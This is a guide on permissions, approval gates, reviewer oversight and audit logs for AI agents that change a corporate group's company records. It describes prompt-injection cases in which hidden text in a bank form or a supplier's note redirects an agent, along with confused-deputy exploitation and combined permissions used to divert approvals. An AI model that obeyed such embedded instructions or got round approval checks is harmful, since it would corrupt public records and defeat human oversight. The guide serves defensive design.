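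Finally, the check works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put it. A control close to the model has the most information about the task, but the agent may reach the database by another route. A control inside the database is hard to bypass, but it may be able to identify only the calling account. The group can use both, with a permission check that takes the task into account and an entity management system that lets the agent's account submit only proposals.

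### Why an instruction is weaker

The group could instead write "never change the register of members" in the agent's instructions. This is easy, but the model processes the instruction as text, like everything else it reads, and nothing forces it to comply. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, systems broke at least one explicit prohibition in about one trial in eleven. IMDA warns that an agent may "forget" such instructions, that someone may bypass them, and that users tend to write them inconsistently. The wording matters much less if the agent's account cannot change the register.

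Instructions remain useful where nobody can write a precise rule. For example, no simple program can recognise the substance of legal advice in a task description, so the group should tell the agent to leave such advice out. The group should also avoid giving the agent the advice at all.

Prompt injection makes the case for system limits much stronger. Suppose a bank's form contains an instruction, in tiny white type, to raise Evans's signing limit to £500,000. The assistant secretary does not notice it, but the model receives it as text, just like her request. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a problem of authority. The group allowed the agent to read the form but not to follow instructions in it. The damage depends on what the agent can do at that moment, however crude or clever the hidden text is.

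Filters that look for hidden instructions help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. If the agent can only propose changes, the attacker also has to get the change past the person who approves it.

### Checking every action

Some systems check permissions only once, when the agent starts. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps using its earlier permissions, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. From there, the attacker can reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

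Permissions can go out of date without an attack. Suppose the agent starts on the Palmer changes at 9:00, with permission for 12 companies. At 11:00 the other shareholder in the joint venture objects, and the secretary removes that company from the task. If the agent relies on the 9:00 check, it will keep working on the joint venture, but a check on every call will stop it the next time it makes a call for that company.

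A program can check every action consistently, even when there are thousands, without asking a person each time. People who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

### The confused deputy

The agencies use an invented procurement agent to show how someone can exploit an agent's permissions. To avoid delays, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses.

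An attacker who isn't authorized to approve payments can send carefully worded requests to an agent that is, and get it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the actions appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own powers for someone who does not have them. An AI agent can become one without exceeding its permissions if the organisation checks what the agent is allowed to do but not who is making the request.

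An agent can leak confidential information without any attacker. Suppose a manager at the group's property company, who has no access to the board portal, asks the agent whether the parent's board has decided to sell the company. If the agent can read the whole portal, it may tell her.

One remedy is to give the agent only the rights of the person it is working for. The manager would then learn nothing from the portal. But the company secretary can change every register in the group, so an agent working for her could too. The agent could instead have fixed rights of its own, which would also let it work when nobody is logged in. But that brings back the confused deputy problem, because anyone who can send the agent a request can use its rights.

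The better rule is to allow an action only when both the agent and the user it is working for have permission. If the agent may propose dates at 12 companies and a trainee looks after three of them, the agent can propose dates at only those three when it works for the trainee. Scheduled work has no user whose rights could limit the agent's, so the group should keep the agent's rights for that work to a minimum, such as reading due dates.

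The user's restrictions can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the user wanted only a summary. The payment system recognises a valid account and pays. Each handover should include the user's identity and the limits of the task, and the second agent should never receive broader rights than the first.

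### How much access, and for how long

An agent's rights to a record have three levels. A right to read lets the agent see the record, a right to propose lets it queue a suggested change without affecting the record, and a right to commit lets it put the change into effect. Many business systems offer only "view" and "edit". In that case, the group needs a separate queue for proposed changes and an ordinary program that has the editing right and applies the approved ones.

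Commit rights save approvers' time, so there is good reason to grant them where a mistake would do little harm. A mistake in a director's dates could do more. Read rights also need a reason, because an agent can't disclose data it has never received. To propose Palmer's end date, the agent needs her permanent number but not her home address. The program that fills in the notices can take addresses directly from the database.

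The group also has to choose between standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, and access that ends with a task. Standing access is easier to manage, and no job fails halfway because a permission has expired. But it leaves records open to misuse all year, even if the work takes only a few weeks. For high-impact actions, the Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that are issued when the agent needs them and expire when the job is complete.

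Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data privacy technology, sets such limits for the AI agent that handles its own monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the head of human resources issues the agent a digital authorisation before each run. It states which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payout. Protected hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. The salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent works with reference numbers instead.

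IMDA's account does not include an error rate. A limit on the total would stop a payment with an extra zero, but not a payroll run that swapped two employees' salaries.

Task-bound access takes more administration than standing access, and its expiry date is a guess at when the work will end. The agent may lose access with notices still outstanding if Companies House takes longer than expected, or keep access it no longer needs if the work finishes early. The Palmer group can end the agent's access when the last acceptance arrives or on 30 April, whichever comes first, and require a named person to extend it. Standing access is reasonable for looking up company numbers.

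Limits on number, value, company and time can then stop some of the mistakes from the earlier examples:

- Number: after 24 changes, the system refuses a 25th. Retries under the same reference do not count.
- Value: a draft that lets Evans sign alone for £500,000 exceeds the £50,000 maximum, so the agent cannot put it in the board portal.
- Company: the property company is not in the task, so the agent cannot propose Evans for its board because the minutes say the directors "considered" him.
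- Time: the meeting date of 12 March is too early to be a start date.

A limit on each action is not enough if the agent can divide one action into several. Under a limit of £1 million per contract, two £900,000 contracts with the same supplier would both pass. The system has to add up related amounts, and somebody must define "related". A limit on speed, such as ten proposals an hour, would also give the deputy secretary time to read them and give someone a chance to notice if the agent started repeating an error.

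### When harmless permissions combine

Two permissions that seem safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, an agent might be allowed to update telephone numbers and email addresses in the staff directory, and to propose changes to directors' records, which the deputy secretary has to approve. If the system sends approval requests to the deputy secretary's address in the directory, the agent can change that address and divert the requests. Anyone who controls the agent through a prompt injection could then approve its proposals.

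A check on each call separately will not catch this, because it allows both. Surapani and colleagues argue that permissions should also depend on what the agent did earlier in the task. They suggest, for example, that an agent that has read outside material should lose write permission until the system authorises it again. Under this rule, the Palmer group's agent could not update the directory in the same session after opening a bank's form. The rule will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because the agent's job is to read a letter and then propose a change.

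Combining information is harder to control than combining actions. An agent that can see the chair's calendar, the list of pending identity checks and a draft agenda might work out that the finance director is leaving, even though this isn't written in any of them. It could then mention this to someone who isn't authorized to know. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism for limiting an agent's inferences from several sources to those its task requires.

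Some companies accept this risk because agents are more useful when they can combine information. Stability Solutions, which sells blockchain software, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much company information as possible. If engineers are planning an upgrade, for instance, the agents tell them about planned marketing activities so that the two do not clash. The company gave its agent for outsiders a separate, selected set of data, and staff vet messages before that agent receives them. A company secretary's office holds information that most colleagues may not see, so it should treat even its internal agents more like Stability Solutions' agent for outsiders.

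### Separating duties between agents

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever prepares a change may not also approve it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend applying it to agents by giving them distinct roles, such as an "Orchestrator" that plans and assigns the work, a "Reader" that collects information and an "Actuator" that makes the changes.

In the Palmer group, a reading agent could open the letters and resolutions and return a company name, a person's name, the type of change and a date, but it would have no permission to write anywhere. A records agent would look up the permanent numbers and propose the change without seeing the original documents. An ordinary program would make the approved changes. If a letter contained a hidden instruction to email the board papers to an outsider, the reading agent couldn't follow it without an email tool, and its output would have no field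 for passing the instruction on. IMDA likewise recommends fixed fields over free text between agents. The hidden text might still produce a wrong date, but the records agent could only propose it.

Two agents do not provide separation of duties if they share an account or if one person can change both agents' permissions. No agent should be able to change its own permissions. Two agents built on the same model may also misread a letter in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. A checking agent should at least read the original letter, because the first agent's summary may contain the same mistake as its proposal.

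More agents also mean more accounts and handovers to secure. Two agents for the records and one for the bank proposals are probably enough for 24 changes, with ordinary programs and people doing the rest.

### The Palmer group's permissions

The group's permission table might look like this:

| Who or what | May read | May propose | May put into effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Palmer's letter and the signed resolutions | Nothing | Nothing | Returns four fixed fields |
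| Records agent | Entity records, without home addresses or filing codes | Directors' dates and follow-up tasks | Nothing | 12 companies, two people, 24 changes; closes by 30 April |
| Proposals agent | Templates, articles and the delegation of authority | Bank mandate resolutions | Nothing | Eleven wholly owned companies; Evans's limit no higher than £50,000 |
| Update and filing program | Approved changes, personal details and filing codes | Nothing | Approved dates and notices | One update and one notice for each approved change |
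| Deputy secretary | All papers for the task | Corrections | Approves dates, notices and the filing of bank proposals | Cannot approve her own corrections |
| Treasurer | Approved resolutions and account details | Order of the bank changes | Sends mandates to the bank | The 12 accounts |
| Company secretary | All company records | Joint venture resolutions | Changes the register of members | As the delegation of authority allows |

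Unlike the three agents, the filing program can put decisions into effect, and it holds the codes that count as an officer's signature. The system owner should therefore protect it more tightly than the agents. It is difficult to influence with hidden text because it follows fixed rules and does not read letters.

Before the agents start work, someone should use their accounts to attempt what the table forbids, such as changing the register of members or proposing a date at a thirteenth company. IMDA recommends this kind of test because the system may not enforce a written restriction. Someone should also review the table again whenever a supplier adds a tool. For example, an update that gives the records agent access to email would expand its action-space without the group's approval.

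### Keeping suppliers' agents on their own platforms

The permission table depends on the group controlling what passes between its systems. But many agents come with software the company has bought, and their suppliers want them to work across other products too. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts such agents to their own supplier's platform by default. According to IMDA, MSD reasons that suppliers test their agents on their own platforms but may not have tested everything the agents might do on other platforms.

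MSD also sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and reviews the higher levels more thoroughly. It is building a control that checks agents' actions as they run, and will not enable the higher levels until the control is in place.

IMDA does not estimate the cost of the platform rule, but the Palmer changes suggest where it would arise. The work passes through the board portal, the task tool, the entity management system, the filing software and the bank. If each comes from a different supplier, the portal's agent can find the decision in the minutes but cannot enter the date in the entity management system. Somebody has to copy the values across, and retyping them 24 times risks the errors the group wants to avoid. An ordinary program that transfers approved values would prevent most of these errors, but the group would have to pay for and maintain it.

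The rule also gives less protection when one supplier's platform covers many functions. Diligent sells both a board portal and entity management software, so its agent could read board papers and propose changes to company records without leaving the platform, and the group would still need to set limits within it. The rule might also encourage companies to buy everything from one supplier, which would allow that supplier's agent to do more.

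### What identity standards still lack

A group that wants its limits to work across suppliers needs common standards, but these are incomplete in late 2026. One of the main standards, OAuth, lets a program act for a user in another system without her password. An OAuth permission called "email.send" allows the program to send email, but by itself does not specify the recipients, the task or who made the original request. Newer extensions can carry these details, but according to Surapani and colleagues there is no widely adopted vocabulary for them, so the receiving system may not be able to interpret a limit such as "only the Palmer changes". OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in, can confirm the assistant secretary's identity, but not that she authorised a particular change.

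IMDA, which refers readers to a paper by the OpenID Foundation, notes that current sign-in systems usually expect one individual behind each account. They have difficulty with an agent that works for several people with different rights or starts other agents. Developers are building OAuth 2.1 into the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. This helps a tool identify which program is calling and what general access it has, but the gap in task-level permissions remains. IMDA suggests that companies also add their own controls at the protocol's connection point, such as filtering sensitive data and allowing only approved servers.

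The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage of its work on agent identity and authorisation. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It invited comments until 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions and reduce prompt injection (NIST, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes NIST's demonstration project as planned. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. NIST does not appear to have published a finished guide.

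These gaps matter most where the group's systems connect to someone else's. Companies House, for example, receives a notice from an account with a valid authentication code. Neither the account nor the code shows whether an agent prepared the notice, for whom, or within what limits, so the group has to enforce all of its limits before the filing program uses the code.

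## Placing and running approval gates

The Palmer group has an approval gate just before the filing program uses the authentication code, which is the group's last chance to stop a wrong notice. At an approval gate, the workflow stops until a named person, here the deputy secretary, approves or rejects a specific action.

### Where a gate belongs

IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing anything that could create a liability, and before irreversible ones, such as making a payment or sending a message. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves atypically, for example by opening a database outside its usual work, and lets users add their own gates.

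Director dates and registry notices are clearly high-stakes. Atypical behaviour is easier to overlook because the action may be routine. A follow-up task normally needs only its owner's acceptance, but if the agent creates 40 tasks from one set of minutes, someone should review them before they are sent.

Information leaving the company also needs a gate, even when the recipient is on an approved list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable. The reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file, so a gate on outgoing documents has to show where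 their contents came from.

Some systems let a language model decide when to ask for approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent from Microsoft Research that uses a model to judge whether each action is irreversible or could affect other people. The model is told to require approval when unsure. For company records, a fixed list of actions that require approval is safer. The model could still add a gate when something looks odd, but it should never be able to remove one.

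An approval gate should come after the last step that can alter the content and before the first step that has an effect. If the deputy secretary approves a date and the agent then tidies the form, Companies House receives a form she hasn't approved.

### Approving an action, a batch or a plan

| What the person approves | What they see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | One change and its source | Harmless steps that add up to a harmful one |
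| A batch | Many similar changes together | The one change that differs |
| A plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Wrong values that appear only once work starts, and departures from the plan |
| Nothing in advance; someone reviews the work afterwards | Finished changes, often a sample | Harm done before the review |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down as a matter of taste, since a programmer can dislike a safe plan. A plan for the Palmer changes would let the treasurer see whether the bank changes were in an order that could stop the payroll. It would not reveal a wrong end date, because the agent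 would not have read the letter when it wrote the plan.

Approvals can also carry over from one action to the next. In a coding agent that Tencent built for its engineers, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. IMDA reports that a suspicious variation on a permitted command still needs fresh approval. Carrying approvals over makes sense for commands that programmers repeat all day, but each director change has its own person, company and date, so an earlier approval doesn't show whether the next change should be approved.

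Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that let some harmful actions through. It usually recognised the danger, but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action.

The Palmer group can use several of these methods for different questions. The treasurer approves a plan that sets the order of the bank changes, and the deputy secretary approves each director change. Afterwards, somebody outside her team checks a sample.

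### How a sound gate works

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes a gate as a checkpoint, at which the software halts the agent's run and saves its state before anything outside the run has changed. For Palmer's end date at company 7, the gate would work like this:

1. The agent proposes 31 March. The permission check holds the call and saves the task, the proposed values and the version of each document the agent used.
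2. The software sends the request to someone who may approve that type of change for that company. It cannot be the assistant secretary who asked for the change.
3. The approver sees the old value, the new value, the passage in the source and the consequence. The software takes these from the database and the signed letter and does not rely on the agent's summary.
4. If she approves, the software calculates a fingerprint of what she saw, which is a short code that changes if any character of the content changes.
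5. Just before making the change, the software calculates the fingerprint again. The approval lapses if the two codes differ, if somebody has edited the director's record in the meantime or if the time limit has passed.
6. If she rejects the request or does not answer, nothing happens.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) is also about tying approval to exact content in this way. Without that link, someone could approve Palmer's departure from company 7 and the software could apply the approval to company 8.

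An approval gate should never treat silence as consent, even when a deadline is near. If the deputy secretary is ill, the notice still has to reach Companies House within 14 days, so the gate should send a reminder and then pass the request to her named deputy. IMDA likewise recommends refusing an action by default when the people who supervise it are unreachable.

Rejections need to be designed as carefully as approvals. Song's rule bars an agent from getting around a refusal by using another tool or agent. It may submit a corrected proposal, but the new request should show the earlier rejection and the reason for it. After two rejections, a person can make the change.

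Song also suggests two tests that need no language model. The first confirms that the software halts before any change and saves a usable state. The second checks that the software follows the rules when the run resumes after a simulated approval and after a simulated rejection, which a company is likely to forget to test.

### One request out of 24

On the morning of 1 April, the deputy secretary might receive this request.

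| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Record and file one departure (change 13 of 24) |
| Company | Company 7, with its full name and registered number |
| Person | Ruth Palmer, with her permanent number and job title |
| Old value | Current director, no end date |
| New value | End date 31 March 2027 |
| Source | Palmer's signed letter, page 1: "I will leave the board on 31 March 2027" |
| If approved | The company's record changes today, and Companies House receives a notice that it will publish |
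| If wrong | The public register misstates who the directors are until the company files a correction |
| Requested by | Assistant secretary, through the records agent |
| Time limit | Approval expires at 17:00 on 2 April; filing deadline 14 April |
| Choices | Approve, reject or open the letter |

The same layout would not be enough for Evans. If the agent has picked the wrong man, the name "David Evans" still appears in both the request and the signed resolution, so even a careful reader would find no mismatch. The request also has to include a warning that two employees share this name, along with their job titles and current directorships. An ordinary program can produce that warning by searching the staff list, even if the agent hasn't noticed the problem.

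IMDA advises keeping requests short but suggests including a measure of risk or a confidence score. A confidence score could do harm here, because "98% confident" gives the deputy secretary a reason not to check the date. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much and helped only when its answer was easy to check. The passage from Palmer's letter makes the date easy to check.

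A supplier might offer to put all 24 changes on one screen with a single "approve all" button. If one date is wrong, the approver has to reject 23 correct changes or approve a false one. After reading several nearly identical rows, she is likely to skim the one for the joint venture, whose change depends on a shareholders' resolution rather than board minutes. Because the system records one click for 24 decisions, nobody can tell later whether she looked at any of them.

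Some grouping still makes sense. The 12 appointments all depend on whether the agent has identified the right Evans, and she will probably answer that question better once, with both men's details in front of her, than 12 times. She can then approve each company's change separately, beside its own signed resolution, and deal with the joint venture on a separate screen. If anyone adds a change to the group or edits a date, any approvals this affects lapse.

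### The hours it takes

Suppose the group's agents make 600 proposals a month and each takes three minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes 30 hours a month, most of a working week. If only 180 of them need the deputy secretary's approval, she spends nine hours.

The reduction must not come from removing the gate on director dates. The other 420 proposals in this example are follow-up tasks, which their recipients can accept or refuse. Also checking one in 20 of those tasks would add 21 checks, which take about an hour in total.

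The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of three minutes per proposal. The 180 remaining proposals are probably harder than average, and at five minutes each they would take 15 hours. If a company gives its approver only three hours a month for 180 proposals, the approver has an average of one minute for each, even if company policy requires careful review.

Requests also arrive in clusters. At three minutes each, the 24 Palmer changes would take the deputy secretary 72 minutes to review, on a day when she has other work. The group can limit how many requests the agents may have waiting, so that the agents slow down when she is busy. Song also limits unnecessary referrals, taking account of reviewers' capacity, because an agent could otherwise pass every safety test by sending everything to a person.

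### Whether reviewers catch errors

These hours are worthwhile only if the approver notices mistakes. Three experiments published in 2026 suggest that automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it, affects approvals of agents' actions.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a bare description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the bad requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the screen showed the exact details, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% with a fourth design, which arranged the same facts around the consequence of approving.

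The request for company 7 follows that fourth design, but the evidence for its improvement over the log is weak. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the log and the consequence screen was 7.9 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Each design let through 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. With the extra information on the consequence screen, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, against 16.3 with the bare description, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

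*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the actions that overreached, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

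Anthropic got much worse results in an experiment described in its 2026 article. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect.

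People caught a smaller share of bad requests when those requests were rarer. Bad requests made up half of the total in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where people caught up to 76% of them, and seven of 18 in Yan's, where people caught about 60%. The studies differ in many other ways, so rarity may not be the cause. A company secretary should still take the pattern seriously, because if her agent gets 99% of changes right, she will see about one mistake in every hundred requests, which is closer to Anthropic's conditions than to the other two.

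Professional reviewers might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. The evidence was weaker where experts did a task from their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample, and then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. This suggests that specialists who have already formed a view do not simply follow the AI's advice, but it does not mean they detected 93% of errors, since the advice was often right.

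*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older, less reassuring experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

None of these experiments involved company secretaries. Comparing a date with a signed letter is easier than reading a mammogram or judging a line of code, so the deputy secretary may well catch more errors. The group can find out only by measuring how many the deputy catches and misses.

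### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, which it calls the override rate, and how long they take to decide. A very low override rate or very fast decisions may mean reviewers are approving proposals without reading them.

When an agent rarely makes mistakes, the override rate is a poor measure of how carefully a reviewer checks its proposals. If 1% of proposals are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a month's 180 proposals contain no errors is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. In such a month, a perfect reviewer and one who never looks would both reject nothing. Similarly, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

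Response times are more useful for finding poor reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can open a resolution and compare four facts in five seconds, but a request may stay open for ten minutes only because the approver was doing something else. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Before blaming such a reviewer, the group should check whether she handles the easier companies. If an AI system scores the reviewers, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules on monitoring employees may apply.

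Seeded errors directly measure how well an approver catches mistakes. Somebody outside the approver's team puts a few deliberately wrong proposals among the real ones, such as an appointment dated from the board meeting or one that names the wrong David Evans. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The software must record which proposals are false and be unable to carry them out, even if the approver accepts them. Staff should know that the group does this, but not when.

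A few seeded errors are weak evidence of how reliably an approver catches mistakes. If she catches all ten in a month, we can be 95% confident only that she would catch more than about 74% of similar errors. If she catches 30 out of 30 over three months, that figure rises to about 90%. The seeded errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because catching an obvious error, such as an end date in 1927, doesn't show that she would catch subtler ones.

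### Remedies, tested and untested

The experiments with planted requests show that this method can measure how well reviewers detect errors. They did not test whether it also makes reviewers more careful over time, although that seems plausible because reviewers would encounter errors more often.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, so that they do not approve requests for hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes it along with deliberate friction, meaning steps that slow people down. Detection fell during Anthropic's sessions, which is a good reason to limit how many requests one person handles in a sitting, but Anthropic did not test whether a fresh reviewer would restore the higher rate. In a small team, rotation may also pass requests to someone who does not know the companies.

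For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that a person write a reason before approving or rejecting. It offers no evidence that this improves decisions, and an approver who has to write 180 reasons a month could easily start repeating a stock phrase such as "checked against letter". Asking for a reason only on rejection would probably be worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. Rejecting a request should therefore take no more work than approving it, and the approver can explain a rejection afterwards.

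Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that earlier studies found to reduce over-reliance. The deputy secretary could read Palmer's letter and type in the end date herself, and the software would then show whether it matched the agent's proposal. Typing a date takes a few seconds more, and she can't do it without opening the letter. For Evans, she would choose the right man from the staff list before seeing the agent's choice.

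Training can help reviewers focus on the errors an agent is likely to make. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, teaches the people who review its agents' work where those agents tend to fail, for example with unusual careers. Similar training for a secretary's team could cover shared names, unsigned drafts and meeting dates. IMDA does not report whether X0PA's training improved its users' decisions.

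### Whether gates become a formality

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that human approval without better tools is bound to fail at scale. They rely on the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems. It holds that a controller can keep a system within limits only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. Agents can behave in far more ways than a few reviewers can handle, so oversight becomes a formality. Telukunta and colleagues would keep people in charge but give them tools that let them supervise more.

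User reports fit this argument. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the approval request lacked the information users needed to judge the action.

Others conclude that companies should ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In the model, the safest policy sends her only some actions, because too many requests leave her too tired to notice the dangerous ones. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the paper does not test it on people.

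Yan's experiment did involve people, and it gives the idea little support. In one group, an automated check approved the safer actions and cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. The ten still included all seven actions that went too far, but people in this group blocked only 53.9% of those actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw all 18 requests. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked even fewer, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most kinds of action and then approved the actions when asked. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so a cut from 600 to 180 could still help. But it would be unwise to assume that people examine requests more closely just because there are fewer.

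There is better evidence for changing what the request shows. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the share of bad requests that people approved fell from more than half to about a quarter, with no change in how many requests they saw. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a single-line raw command, so they could be improved a lot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, also recommends previewing an action's effects but treats the benefit as an untested hypothesis.

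A company could hand the approvals to software instead. Anthropic's automated reviewer did far better than its testers, but in an earlier Anthropic evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. It also sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because Anthropic withholds the documents the agent reads so that instructions hidden in them cannot influence the reviewer. Such a reviewer could block an attempt to delete the register, but it could not compare Palmer's end date with her letter. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

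Gates on director changes are therefore worth keeping, but they are not a guarantee. If the agent gets 1% of 180 changes a month wrong, it makes about 22 errors a year. An approver who catches 76% of them lets through about five, and one who catches 14% lets through about 19. If seeded errors show that the deputy secretary's catch rate is closer to 14%, adding another approver may not help much, because each may rely on the other. The group would do better to give her fewer requests and more time, or to take the work back from the agent until her results improve.

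## Keeping an audit log that can prove what happened

Some wrong changes will get past the deputy secretary, and even a correct change can lead to a dispute. Suppose that in January 2028 a haulage firm produces a contract that Ruth Palmer signed for company 7 on 5 April 2027, five days after she left its board. The firm's lawyers ask when the group recorded her departure, who approved the change and when Companies House received the notice. By then the deputy secretary has changed jobs, the software supplier has replaced the agent's model twice, and nobody remembers this change, which was one of 24.

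The group has to base its answer on its audit log, a protected record of what people asked an agent to do, what the agent was allowed to do, what it did and changed, and who approved it.

### What an entry contains

An investigator will want to know who asked for the change, under what authority, what the agent read, what it proposed, which rule or person allowed it, what changed, and what the record said before. Each question needs at least one field. The complete entry for Palmer's end date at company 7 might look like this:

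| Question | Entry 4208 |
|---|---|
| Which change is this? | PAL-13 (task PAL, change 13 of 24) |
| When did it happen? | 1 April 2027, 08:15:09 UTC (09:15 in London) |
| Who asked? | Assistant secretary, staff number 2207, who opened the task on 16 March |
| Under what authority? | Delegation of authority, version 9, clause 4.2; task limited to 12 companies and two people |
| Which software acted? | Reading agent, release 6; records agent, release 14; update program, release 3 |
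| What did the agents read? | Palmer's signed letter, version 1, page 1, fingerprint 7c1e; company 7's director record, version 12 |
| What did the records agent propose? | End date 31 March 2027 for person 0418 at company 7 |
| Which rule applied? | Permission rules, version 22: all six checks passed, approval required |
| Who approved it? | Deputy secretary, staff number 1164, at 08:14:31 UTC; fingerprint of the request she saw, 90bd |
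| What did the record say before? | Current director, no end date (version 12) |
| What does it say now? | End date 31 March 2027 (version 13) |
| What was the result? | Database confirmed the change |
| Where does the entry belong in the log? | Previous entry's fingerprint 7b92; own fingerprint d630 |

The old value is easy to leave out, because many databases keep only the current one. Without the old value, nobody can tell whether the agent filled an empty field or overwrote a date that a colleague had entered. If release 14 of the records agent turns out to misread dates, the group can use the release numbers to find every other change it proposed.

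An entry also needs the exact details of the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined a draft internet standard for authorising agents and found that its minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log built to that minimum could record "update director record" without the date the agent entered, which is the detail people are most likely to dispute.

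*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses similar fields and records what the model proposed separately from what the software then ran. If the two differ, the fault occurred somewhere between the model and the database. The log should also include requests that changed nothing. If the permission check refused the agent's request for 31 May and the agent then proposed 31 March, an investigator should be able to see both attempts.

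### Joining entries from several systems

No single system knows everything in entry 4208. The task tool knows who asked, the approval software knows who approved, and the entity management system knows the old date. Each system therefore has to attach the same identifier, PAL-13, to everything it records about this change, and send a copy to a central log. A search for PAL-13 then returns the history in order:

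| Time (UTC) | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 07:50:02 | Program running the reading agent | Returns company, person, type of change and 31 March from the letter |
| 07:50:06 | Permission check | Holds the records agent's proposal for approval |
| 08:14:31 | Approval software | Deputy secretary approves |
| 08:15:09 | Update program | Enters the end date |
| 08:15:40 | Filing program | Sends the notice to Companies House |
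| 10:02:17 | Filing program | Receives the acceptance |

All the systems should use one time standard. British clocks went forward on 28 March 2027, so if the approval software used London time and the update program used UTC, the approval would appear at 09:14 and the change at 08:15. The group would seem to have changed the record nearly an hour before anyone approved it.

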